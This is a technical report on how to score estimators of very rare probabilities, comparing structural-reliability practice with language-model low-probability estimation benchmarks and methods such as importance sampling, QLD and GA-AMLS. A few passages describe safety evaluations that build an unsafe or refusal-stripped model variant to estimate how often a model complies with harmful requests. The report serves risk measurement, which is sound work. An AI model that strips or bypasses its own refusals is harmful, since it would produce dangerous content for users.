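# Error metrics for estimators of rare probabilities across many targets

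## What has to be scored, and the test data used to do it

A rare-event estimator estimates the probability of something that almost never happens. Structural engineers use such estimators to find the chance that a structure fails under random loads, when each trial requires a simulation that takes a lot of computation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the same problem for a language model producing one particular output that is too rare to turn up in any feasible number of trials. A chance of one in a billion can matter if the system runs billions of times, or if the event is more common in use than it was in testing. Scoring an estimator means comparing its answers with the right ones, which requires test problems whose answers are already known from a method that uses much more computation.

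A target is one event whose probability the estimator has to find, such as one failure mode of a structure or one output token (a word or piece of a word) of a language model. In this report, p is the target's true probability, p̂ is the estimate, and r = p̂/p is their ratio, so r = 10 is a tenfold overestimate and r = 0.1 is a tenfold underestimate.

### Why counting is not enough

Naive sampling draws n random cases and reports p̂, the fraction in which the event occurs. The mean of p̂ over endless repetitions equals p. But p̂ can only be a multiple of 1/n, so when p is well below 1/n, the closest possible estimate is zero. An estimate of zero can't distinguish a one-in-a-million event from a one-in-a-billion event.

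The number of occurrences in n draws roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean np, so a run has no occurrences with probability about e^(−np). The figures below are for n = 2¹⁶ = 65,536 draws.

| True probability p | Runs that return zero | r when the event occurs once |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 52% | 1.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 94% | 15 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99.3% | 153 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99.93% | 1,526 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.993% | 15,259 |

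At p = 10⁻⁵, about half of naive sampling runs return zero, and most of the others land within a factor of three or so of p. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* states that naive sampling on this budget would "almost never" give a positive estimate, which is fair for the rarer targets but too strong at p = 10⁻⁵. At p = 10⁻⁹, only one run in about 15,000 contains the event, and that run overestimates p by a factor of about 15,000. These two factors cancel, so the average over runs can be right even though every run is badly wrong.

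Taking more samples fixes this, but the number needed grows as the probability shrinks. For naive sampling, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation over repeated runs divided by the mean) is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes n = 100/p samples. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule as 10ᵏ⁺² samples for a probability near 10⁻ᵏ. For a language model event with probability 10⁻⁹, that is about 10¹¹ samples, which is also the figure in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). If each sample were a one-minute structural simulation, running them all on one machine would take about 190,000 years.

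### Why plain squared error fails

The average of (p̂ − p)² is nearly useless for scoring an estimator on a few hundred targets whose p ranges from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, even though it is the obvious choice.

If a target has probability 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 10% too high, the squared error is 10⁻¹². If a target has probability 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is zero, the worst possible underestimate, the squared error is 10⁻¹⁸, a million times smaller. An estimate for the 10⁻⁹ target would have to be about a thousand times too high to produce the same squared error as the 10% overestimate of the more common target. An estimator could therefore return zero for every target below 10⁻⁷ and barely change the average squared error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) plots this effect for a fixed tenfold overestimate. The squared error is 81p², which varies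 by a factor of 10⁸ as p goes from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, even though the relative error, which is what matters here, stays the same.

People still compare mean squared errors in this setting. In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues used them to judge that a faster variant of one estimator had kept its accuracy on a sample of 350 reference values. If they computed the errors on raw probabilities rather than logarithms, the most common events in the sample will have determined the result, which is then weak evidence of accuracy on the rare ones.

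The usual remedy is a loss that depends only on r, so a tenfold error gets the same penalty however rare the event is. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which is one of these.

### Spread, systematic error and variation across targets

Choosing a loss that depends only on r does not settle which kind of error the final score measures. Estimators use random numbers, so two runs on the same target give different answers, a variation called run-to-run spread. Systematic error is the difference between p and the average estimate over infinitely many runs on that target. This error can vary between targets. For example, an estimator may be tenfold too high on one token and a hundredfold too low on another.

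In logarithms the parts add up neatly. Let e(i, j) = log₁₀ r for run j on target i, let m(i) be the mean of these errors over the runs on target i, and let m be the mean of the m(i) over all targets. Then

e(i, j) = m + [m(i) − m] + [e(i, j) − m(i)].

Here m is the error common to all targets, the first bracket is what is peculiar to target i, and the second bracket is the luck of the run. With equal numbers of runs per target, the total variance of the log error is the variance of m(i) across targets plus the average variance within a target. (This only works for positive estimates, since zero has no logarithm. Also, an estimator that is right on average but noisy has a mean log error below zero, by Jensen's inequality, so "systematic error" on the log scale is not quite the statistician's bias.)

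The distinction matters because it determines how an error can be corrected. If an estimator returns 10p for every target in every run, anyone who knows this can divide by ten and get p exactly. If it returns 10p for half the targets and p/10 for the other half, and the halves are the same in every run, neither a constant correction nor repeated runs will fix it. If a coin toss decides between 10p and p/10 for each target in each run, repetition helps, because the geometric mean of many runs approaches p. But if the experimenter runs each target only once, the last two estimators produce the same scatterplot and the same average loss.

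Reliability studies mostly report spread and systematic error for each problem separately. *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025), for example, has a table for each test problem, with columns for the mean number of model calls, the mean failure probability, the relative error (p̂ − p)/p as a percentage, and what appears to be the coefficient of variation. One row has a relative error of 9.67% and a variation of 1.47%, so the two columns measure different things. Such tables include no figure for how the error changes from one problem to the next.

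Language model studies usually run the estimator once per target instead, then average over hundreds of targets, which combines all three kinds of error into one number. Parulekar and Liu did this for their main results, then checked what it hid by running two estimators five times on each of 264 targets. Run-to-run spread made up at most 1.2% of the variance of the log error in any setting, with a median of 0.2%. The typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, while the standard deviation between targets ranged from 0.6 to 3.1. For those two estimators, one run per target therefore loses very little, and nearly all the scatter in the plots comes from errors that more runs would reproduce. They did not repeat the importance samplers, which depend much more on whether a run happens to find the event, so the result may not hold for them.

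Yang and colleagues repeated their estimates rather than relying on the usual single run. They studied 319 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹ and used 64,000 samples per estimator on each event, enough for 500 separate estimates of 128 samples. Their score for an event is the 95th percentile of |log₁₀ r| over the repeated estimates. A score of 1 means that at least 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The score reflects both spread and systematic error on one target but does not separate them.

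### The Wu and Hilton test data

Most of the evidence on how different losses rank language model estimators comes from one set of test problems, which Wu and Hilton built at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

The models are small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Given an input, a model assigns a score called a logit to each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest logit. This step is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the input, which is drawn from one of eight distributions. These include hexadecimal characters, Python tokens ending in a colon, English words, and the phrase "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capitals and punctuation. Within each distribution, the tokens at different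 positions are independent. The target is the event that the model outputs one chosen token. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of "tree", where outputting that token counts as the catastrophe.

The token "tree" is harmless, and the Alignment Research Center concedes that a simple filter could block any single token that did cause concern. The set-up is attractive because the right answers can be measured. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each distribution and counted how often each token ranked first. They use the resulting fraction, the reference probability, in place of p when they score an estimate. At 10⁻⁹ this fraction rests on about four occurrences, so it is noisy. From the tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, they then picked 256 at random for each model and distribution. The hexadecimal inputs yielded only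 159 such tokens in the 2-layer model and 135 in the 4-layer one, so the totals for the three models are 2,048, 1,951 and 1,927 targets.

An estimator is allowed roughly 2¹⁶ model calls per target, 1/65,536 of the number used to compute the references, though one of the samplers described below used 50% more samples. This is the n in the table above, so naive sampling is nearly useless on most of the targets. To avoid tuning their methods to the test, the developers used only four of the distributions until they had settled every detail, then tested on the other four.

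### The estimators

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution under which the event is common, then reweights them to recover the original probability. If f(x) is the original probability of input x and g(x) is its probability under the new distribution, the estimate is the average of f(x)/g(x) over the sampled inputs, counting zero whenever the event does not occur. With enough samples, the estimate approaches the true probability, provided g gives nonzero probability to every input that produces the event. A small sample can miss all of those inputs, which makes the estimate zero.

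Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds g one position at a time. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at a position would raise the target's logit, and gives more probability to tokens that would raise it more. Because it treats the positions separately, it cannot specifically favor combinations of tokens, such as inputs whose last two tokens match.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs on which the target's logit is already high. The Alignment Research Center found that ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, and attributed this to interactions between tokens mattering more as models grow. When Cao and colleagues applied MHIS to GPT-2, a larger model, its estimates were far off with the same budget. They guess that the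 walk rarely reached the inputs that matter.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final internal activations on n ordinary inputs, with no search for inputs that produce the target token. It splits each activation into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder to make n² synthetic activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. With n = 2¹⁶, the smallest positive estimate is 2⁻³², or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below the probability of the rarest target. Recombining treats the part and the remainder as independent, but the method only makes them uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD overestimates, most of all on the rarest targets. They also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its results, so their QLD scores are not interchangeable with Wu and Hilton's.

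Gaussian Logit Difference is a simple baseline. It records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit on ordinary inputs, fits a normal distribution to that gap, and uses the fit to estimate the probability that the gap closes.

The best constant is a single number used as the estimate for every target, chosen using the reference probabilities to minimize the loss. It stands in for naive sampling, which Hilton describes as "just like guessing a constant" at these probabilities. An estimator that can't clearly beat it provides little information about which tokens are rarer than others.

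Parulekar and Liu introduced Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) in July 2026. Like QLD, it works on activations, but it approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 activations. Each round discards the 60% on which the target token is furthest from being the model's top prediction, copies the rest to bring the total back to 2,000, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below that round's cutoff. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round, each about 0.4, so a target with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. The random moves follow a probability distribution fitted to ordinary activations. If the fit is poor in the tails, the estimate will be wrong, and repeating it won't correct the error.

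For each target, GA-AMLS also needs 800 to 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations as QLD and takes 3 to 7 times as long as the importance samplers. Scores that compare it with the other methods therefore measure accuracy without adjusting for compute.

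## Scoring repeated runs on one problem

Reliability engineers usually test an estimator on one problem at a time. They choose a problem whose failure probability p they already know, run the method on it R times with fresh random numbers, and report four figures:

- the mean of the R estimates;
- the relative bias, which is the mean minus p, divided by p;
- the coefficient of variation;
- the average number of model evaluations per run.

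*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) gives a worked example of subset simulation, an engineering method related to GA-AMLS that also multiplies the fractions of samples kept at successive stages. In one run, each of nine stages kept the tenth of its 3,000 samples closest to failure. Of the final 3,000 samples, 582 were failures, so the estimate was 0.1⁹ × 0.194 = 1.94 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true probability was 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰, so r was about 1.5.

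Over 100 such runs, the mean estimate was 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the coefficient of variation was 0.74. Each run used about 30,000 samples. With that many samples, naive sampling would give a nonzero estimate in only about four runs in a million.

The estimated relative bias is −7%, but the mean of R runs has a relative standard error equal to the coefficient of variation divided by √R. With 100 runs that is 7.4%, so the −7% could easily be chance. Distinguishing a true bias of this size from zero at two standard errors would take over 400 runs. A relative bias is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

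### The coefficient of variation of naive sampling

For naive sampling, no repeated runs are necessary, because the spread follows from p and n. Each draw scores 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Such a score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The estimate p̂ is the average of n independent scores, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, δ:

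δ = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

Since np is the expected number of occurrences, δ is roughly one over the square root of the number of occurrences. A coefficient of variation of 10% therefore needs about 100 occurrences, which gives the 10ᵏ⁺² rule from the previous section. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (Sudret, 2012) and *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (Konakli and Sudret, 2016) both derive the rule this way.

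Beck and Zuev (2015) point out in *Rare Event Simulation* that nothing else enters the formula, not even the number of random inputs or the shape of the failure region. This makes naive sampling a good benchmark even where it would take too much computation to run.

On a real structure p is unknown, so engineers substitute the estimate, as Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret (2011) describe in *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis*. If the event occurred h times in n draws, the reported coefficient of variation is then about 1/√h, which is undefined when h is zero. Beck and Zuev also give a Bayesian version, which initially assumes that every value of p is equally likely. After the n draws, the uncertainty about p has a coefficient of variation of about 1/√(h + 1). This equals 100% when the event never occurred and approaches the ordinary figure as h grows. Both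 versions are computed from a single run, and if that run was unlucky, they can be far smaller than the true spread. On a test problem, measuring the spread across runs is safer.

### Combining bias and spread

Relative bias and the coefficient of variation combine into one figure, the relative root-mean-square error. Let μ be the mean of p̂ over endless runs, and write p̂ − p as (p̂ − μ) + (μ − p). Squaring this and averaging over runs removes the cross term, because p̂ − μ averages to zero. Dividing by p² leaves

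E[(p̂ − p)²]/p² = ((μ − p)/p)² + Var(p̂)/p².

The left side is the squared relative root-mean-square error. On the right are the squared relative bias and the relative variance. (The relative variance divides by p², while the coefficient of variation divides by μ. If b is the relative bias, the relative variance is (1 + b)²δ², so the two agree only when the bias is small.)

In the subset simulation example, the relative root-mean-square error is about 69%, nearly all of it from spread. The two figures in the Kriging-HDMR row quoted earlier combine to an error of about 9.8%, nearly all of it from bias. Averaging 50 runs would barely reduce the Kriging-HDMR error, but it would cut the subset simulation error to about 12% if the bias really is −7%, or to under 10% if there is no bias.

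Subset simulation is biased because its samples are correlated and it chooses its stages from the same samples it uses for the estimate. But according to *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Methods for Subset Simulation in Reliability Analysis* (2017), the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples, and is negligible beside the coefficient of variation, which shrinks only as 1/√N. Methods that replace the structural model with a faster approximation have no such guarantee. More samples make their estimates more repeatable but don't remove the approximation's error.

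### Accounting for cost

Any sampler can lower its coefficient of variation by drawing more samples, so these coefficients are comparable only at equal computational effort. Au, Ching and Beck tried three variants of subset simulation on three problems in *Application of Subset Simulation Methods to Reliability Benchmark Problems*. According to Beck and Zuev, a hybrid variant was slightly more accurate than the original at the same computational effort. To tune subset simulation, *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) varies the fraction of samples that survives each stage, holding the total number of samples constant, to find the smallest coefficient of variation. Fractions from 0.1 to 0.3 are about equally good.

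When budgets differ, engineers working with subset simulation use the unit coefficient of variation, δ√N, where N is the total number of model evaluations. If δ falls as 1/√N, this product doesn't depend on the budget. It can be read as the coefficient of variation per evaluation. Dividing its square by δ² gives the number of evaluations needed to reach a given δ.

The unit coefficient of variation is about 1/√p for naive sampling. For subset simulation, Beck and Zuev's formula reduces to 6 log₁₀(1/p) with their usual constants. They also describe an importance sampler for linear structures under Gaussian loads. It uses the known probability of failure at each moment, and its unit coefficient of variation is close to 1 however small p is.

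| Method | δ√N at p = 10⁻⁶ | δ√N at p = 10⁻⁹ | Evaluations for δ = 10% at 10⁻⁶ | Evaluations for δ = 10% at 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 1,000 | 31,600 | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ |
| Subset simulation | 36 | 54 | 130,000 | 290,000 |
| Importance sampling, linear structures | about 1 | about 1 | about 100 | about 100 |

Beck and Zuev also express the gain as a relative efficiency, the number of samples naive sampling needs divided by the number the method needs for the same coefficient of variation. This equals the squared ratio of the unit coefficients of variation. For subset simulation at p = 10⁻⁶, it is about 770, which they round to 800. At p = 10⁻⁹, the same formula gives about 340,000. An efficiency figure means very little without p, since nearly all of this increase comes from naive sampling getting worse as p falls.

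Such figures also depend on assumptions about the method. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) reports that an idealised version of the algorithm needs 29,700 evaluations to reach 10% at p = 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the figure in the table. Most of the gap comes from a factor of four that Beck and Zuev include for the correlation between successive samples.

Counting model evaluations is a fair measure of computation when the model takes up most of the running time. Otherwise, the standard practice is to multiply the variance by the expected computing time, on the grounds that doubling the time roughly halves the variance. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues warn in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that expected time can mislead if running times vary wildly, because a fixed time limit may then expire before a single run finishes. The product can also mislead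 for a biased estimator, whose squared error stops falling once the bias dominates. GA-AMLS needs far more computation than QLD, but almost all the error that Parulekar and Liu measured was repeatable, so multiplying variance by computing time would be of little help in choosing between them.

### Savings reported for language models

Recent language model work also reports savings over naive sampling, but doesn't measure them at an equal coefficient of variation.

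In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. The randomness is in the model's output, whereas in Wu and Hilton's test data it is in the input. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, and used its answers for importance sampling. They report that 500 to 1,000 importance samples per query match 10,000 brute-force samples, a 10- to 20-fold reduction. They measure error as the average log-ratio between an estimate and the 10,000-sample reference.

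The saving therefore depends on how accurate the reference is. At p = 10⁻⁴, the example Angell and colleagues give for 500 samples, 10,000 ordinary draws contain the event once on average, and the estimate's coefficient of variation is 100%. Reducing it to 10% would take a million draws. Agreement with the reference is therefore meaningful evidence at p = 10⁻² but rather weak evidence at 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out every query for which the reference was zero. For Olmo 3 7B, one of their five models, only 18% of the 313 harmful queries produced any harmful answer in 10,000 draws. The sample counts also exclude the search for a good unsafe model, although they ran that search on a tenth of the queries and reused the result for the rest.

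Naive sampling reportedly needed up to 30 times as many rollouts (complete sampled responses) as a newer method, Logit Path Extrapolation, to score equally well on one test. The newer method mixes the token scores of a model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a version that has lost its tendency to refuse. It measures how often the mixtures comply with a harmful request, at settings where compliance is common, then extends a straight line through the logarithms of those rates to estimate the original model's rate. The test used prompts on which the original model never complied in 100 rollouts, split by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a random prompt from the complying group gets a higher estimate than a random prompt from the other group.

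Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the estimates. The 30-fold figure therefore measures the saving in sorting prompts by risk, and a method could achieve it even if every probability it estimated were badly wrong. The figure also can't be compared with Angell and colleagues' 10 to 20 or Beck and Zuev's 800. However, the same test included importance sampling, which needed more rollouts than the new method, so the ranking of those two methods on that task is better supported than either headline number.

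### What happens as p approaches zero

Efficiency figures apply to a single value of p. Theorists study how the error grows as an event becomes rarer, for example as an engineer raises the load threshold that defines failure. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, call relative variance the most common measure of accuracy for importance sampling, and say the usual goal is to make it grow slower than exponentially as the event gets rarer.

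Two definitions make this precise, both of which L'Ecuyer and colleagues state for estimators without bias. Let σ be the standard deviation of p̂ at a fixed budget. The estimator has bounded relative error if σ/p stays below some fixed number as p goes to 0. It has logarithmic efficiency if

ln E[p̂²] / (2 ln p) → 1 as p → 0.

The second condition, logarithmic efficiency, is weaker. E[p̂²] is never less than p², so it can't shrink faster than p² does. Logarithmic efficiency requires E[p̂²] to shrink at that rate, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of 1/p. For example, an estimator whose relative variance grows like the square of ln(1/p) is logarithmically efficient, but its relative error is unbounded.

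Of the three methods in the table, only the importance sampler for linear structures has bounded relative error. Subset simulation has logarithmic efficiency, leaving aside its small bias, because Beck and Zuev's formula for it contains the squared logarithm just mentioned. Naive sampling has neither property. Its σ/p is about 1/√(np), which grows without limit as p shrinks, and E[p̂²] is close to p/n, so the ratio of logarithms tends to 1/2 instead of 1.

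These properties are useful for choosing a method but make poor scores. A sampler whose coefficient of variation is 50 at every p satisfies the stronger definition, even though its error is large. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that even bounded relative error does not guarantee that a reasonable number of runs will measure the spread correctly, since that depends on the estimator's fourth moment. Both definitions also apply to a single event that gets steadily rarer. Wu and Hilton's targets are unrelated tokens, so a plot of error against p mixes the effect of rarity with every other difference between tokens.

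### The reliability index and a benchmark of 20 problems

Engineers often report a failure probability p as a reliability index, β = −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A normal variable has probability p of exceeding its mean by more than β standard deviations. A probability of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to β = 4.26, and 10⁻⁹ to β = 6.00.

Sudret traces the index to a geometric definition by Hasofer and Lind in 1974. They transformed the random inputs into independent standard normal variables and defined β as the distance from the origin to the nearest point of failure. If the boundary of the failure region is flat, p equals Φ(−β) exactly. The current definition instead computes β from p. In *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that the concept is deeply embedded in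 design codes around the world.

As a scale for scoring, β compresses errors, and it compresses them more when p is smaller. A tenfold overestimate at p = 10⁻⁵ moves β from 4.26 to 3.72, a change of 13%. At p = 10⁻⁹ it moves β from 6.00 to 5.61, a change of 6%. The reason is that p falls roughly as e^(−β²/2), so a small change in ln p changes β by about that amount divided by β. To a good approximation,

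relative error in β ≈ |ln r| / β².

Relative error in the index β is roughly the log error divided by β², so the same log error counts for less on a rarer target. The metric is therefore not scale-invariant, and averaging it over mixed targets gives the common ones more weight. Multiplying each relative error by β² roughly corrects for this. An estimate of zero makes β infinite, and one such run makes the mean β of any set of runs infinite too.

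*Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021), the largest benchmark in this style, shows the practical effect of the choice of β. It compared 39 strategies on 20 problems, with failure probabilities from 3.14 × 10⁻² down to 1.32 × 10⁻⁷ and between 2 and 100 random inputs. Each strategy combined a surrogate (a cheap approximation fitted to a limited number of real model evaluations) with a sampling algorithm, a rule for choosing the next evaluation and a rule for stopping. Each strategy ran 15 times on each problem, or 10 times on the 100-input one. Most reference values came from naive sampling, continued until the estimate's coefficient of variation reached 1%. Those for four of the rarest problems came from subset simulation with oversized settings.

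One study measured accuracy as the relative error in β for each run. It ranked the strategies by this error, by the number of model evaluations, and by the product of the two, after dividing the evaluations by the median for that problem. In the ranking by evaluations, it placed any run with an error above 5% at the bottom, so that a strategy couldn't rank first by stopping too early.

Moustapha and colleagues combined the results from the 20 problems by counting how often each strategy came close to the best result from any strategy on the same problem and repetition, rather than by averaging the errors. An error counted as close if it was within 10 times the smallest error, and a number of evaluations counted as close if it was within 3 times the smallest number. They also showed results for looser and stricter limits. The strategy that led on evaluations was within a factor of two of the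 best in 69% of runs and within a factor of five in 88%. A different strategy led on error, and none was best on every problem.

Counting near-wins stops one hard problem from dominating the result, but it also hides how badly a strategy fails. An index off by 15% and one off by 90% can each count as one miss. The limit is also unstable, because the smallest of 39 errors may be almost zero by luck, and then even a good estimate can have an error more than ten times as large.

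The 5% tolerance allows p̂ to be wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on the benchmark's most common failure and about 4 on its rarest. Even so, Moustapha and colleagues found larger relative errors in β, on average, for problems where β is 3.5 or more (p below about 2 × 10⁻⁴). Since the same relative error in β corresponds to a larger relative error in p on those problems, the loss of accuracy in the probabilities must be greater than their plots suggest.

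## When repeated runs agree on a wrong answer

The coefficient of variation compares repeated runs with their own mean, so it does not measure how far that mean is from p. If every run contains the same error, the runs agree closely and the coefficient is small.

### A missed failure region

Suppose a structure fails if a load x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, rises above 5.2 or falls below −4.775. The chance of a load above 5.2 is 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ and the chance of one below −4.775 is 9.0 × 10⁻⁷, so the failure probability p is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. An engineer who knows only about the upper limit uses importance sampling to estimate p. Each run draws 200,000 loads from a normal distribution centred on 5.2 and reweights them.

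About half the draws land above 5.2, so each run has about 100,000 failures. Their estimates differ by about 0.5%, and twenty runs will almost certainly all fall within 2% of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. That answer is ten times too low because the sampler never visits the region that holds 90% of the failure probability.

The relative bias of −90% reveals the error on a test problem, but it can't be computed for a real structure, where p is unknown. The usual checks don't detect the error either. One of them is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each failure in the sample. It estimates how many equally weighted failures would be as informative. Here it is about 29,000 out of 100,000, which looks adequate.

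This estimator is still unbiased, because the sampler gives the lower region a positive probability, about 10⁻²³ per draw. A run that landed there would return a probability estimate of several hundred billion, and these rare runs supply 90% of the estimator's mean. They also make its true coefficient of variation about 1.4 billion, whereas twenty runs would show 0.5%. Repeating the run doesn't help, since twenty runs of 200,000 draws are no more likely to reach the lower region than one run of 4 million.

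If the engineer centres the sampler on −4.775 instead, the runs agree on 9.0 × 10⁻⁷, which is only 10% low. This estimate is good enough for most purposes, even though the true coefficient of variation is still over 100 million because the sampler now almost never reaches loads above 5.2. The measured coefficient can also be misleading, since it can be tiny when the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

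This failure is known to affect a standard method that uses large deviations theory to find the most likely way for a rare event to happen and then samples around it. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, gave cases where the method provably does badly. In some, the variance falls more slowly than that of a naive estimator. In others, it grows as the event gets rarer, and it can even be infinite. In all of their examples the event can happen in more than one way, and their fixes give explicit weight to the less likely ways. In the load example, drawing half the loads around each limit reduces the true coefficient of variation to about 0.7%, but this requires knowing that both limits exist.

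### Skewed estimates

An unbiased estimator can also be wrong in nearly every run. For example, an estimator that returns 100p in 1% of runs and zero in the rest has a mean of 0.01 × 100p = p, so it is unbiased. Its mean square is 0.01 × (100p)² = 100p², so its variance is 100p² − p² = 99p² and its coefficient of variation is √99, or about 10.

A handful of runs will usually miss this. If they all return zero, the measured coefficient of variation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If exactly one of R runs returns a positive estimate, the coefficient is √R regardless of the estimate's size (with the usual R − 1 in the variance). This is the highest value that any R non-negative estimates can give.

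| Number of runs | Chance that every run returns zero | Largest coefficient of variation the runs can show |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 82% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 10 |
| 300 | 5% | 17 |

With twenty runs, the measured figure is always less than half the true one. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one positive estimate.

Estimates that are all zero look suspicious, but repeated runs can also agree on a wrong nonzero value. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) describe such a case in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. A sampler picks one of N points at random. Every point has a weight of 1/2 except one, whose weight is (N + 1)/2, so the average weight is 1. With a million points and 1,000 draws per run, 99.9% of runs miss the heavy point and return exactly 0.5, half the true average. Twenty runs have a 98% chance of being identical, although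 the true coefficient of variation of a run's estimate is about 16.

### How many draws importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis also worked out how large a sample has to be before the ratio r settles near 1. As before, let f(x) be the original probability of an input and g(x) its probability under the sampler. For an input that produces the event, define

W(x) = f(x) / (p g(x)).

The ratio r for a run is the average of W over the draws, where draws without the event count as zero. Let D be the average of ln W over inputs that produce the event, weighted by their original probabilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of g from the original distribution restricted to the event. The required sample size is roughly e^D, provided ln W stays fairly close to D. For naive sampling, W is always 1/p, so e^D = 1/p, the sample size at which the event occurs once on average.

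Their theorem bounds the error on both sides of this threshold. If n = e^(D+t), the average of |r − 1| is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln W > D + t/2).

If n = e^(D−t), the chance that r reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln W ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The second bound matters for scoring because it implies that an importance sampler with far too few draws will usually underestimate, even if it is unbiased.

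Choosing the sample size by the coefficient of variation requires more draws than this, sometimes far more. e^D is at most 1 + δ₁², where δ₁ is the coefficient for a single draw. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples reweights 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give about 3,700 draws from the divergence and 2.8 million from the variance, though ln W varies enough here to spread the threshold over a factor of about 50 on either side of 3,700. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a sampler whose mean squared error is infinite while D is finite, so a finite sample still gives accurate estimates. Rare, very large weights dominate the variance but affect D less, because D uses their logarithms.

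In practice nobody knows D, so engineers estimate the variance from the weights they drew. Chatterjee and Diaconis call this a fundamentally flawed test of convergence. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have dropped below it, and that this size depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. Their bound on that sample size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is an objection in principle. The coin example is better practical evidence, since the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million and was misleading about the actual error.

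They suggest instead using the largest weight's share of the sum of all weights, averaged over repeated simulations. If this average share is above a threshold such as 1%, the sample is too small. But a small share doesn't prove that the sample is large enough, as their million-point example shows. In the load example, the largest weight is about 0.007% of the total, so the tenfold underestimate passes this test too.

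The load example also shows how e^D can underestimate the number of draws needed. D averages ln W over both failure regions, so e^D comes to about 6 × 10²⁰, but reaching the lower region takes about 10²³ draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with an exact condition. Along a sequence of problems, r converges to 1 if and only if W/n converges to zero in probability, for failures drawn in proportion to their original probabilities. W/n is the amount that one such failure would add to r if the sampler drew it. So a sample is large enough when almost none of p comes from failures that could each noticeably change the estimate. In the load example, 90% of p comes from failures that would each add roughly 10¹⁷ or more to r.

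Beh and colleagues also derive a simpler requirement. If the sampler produces the event with probability s per draw, a run of n draws returns zero with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so ns has to be large to make a zero estimate unlikely. The engineer's sampler easily meets this requirement, with s = 1/2, but a run can find many failures and still miss a region where failures occur.

### Repeatable errors in language model estimators

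Missed regions and skew are sampling problems, so a large enough budget would eventually fix them. GA-AMLS and QLD also approximate the distribution of activations, and no budget corrects the error this introduces. The repeated-run study by Parulekar and Liu showed that nearly all of the two methods' error recurs in every run.

The study used ten combinations of model and input distribution: all eight distributions on the 2-layer model, plus the hexadecimal inputs on the 1-layer and 4-layer models. Parulekar and Liu took 24 targets from each combination, spread over the range of p. They added eight more from each of the three combinations where GA-AMLS most often gave severe underestimates, choosing the targets with the worst underestimates in the original single runs. This gave 264 targets, with five runs on each.

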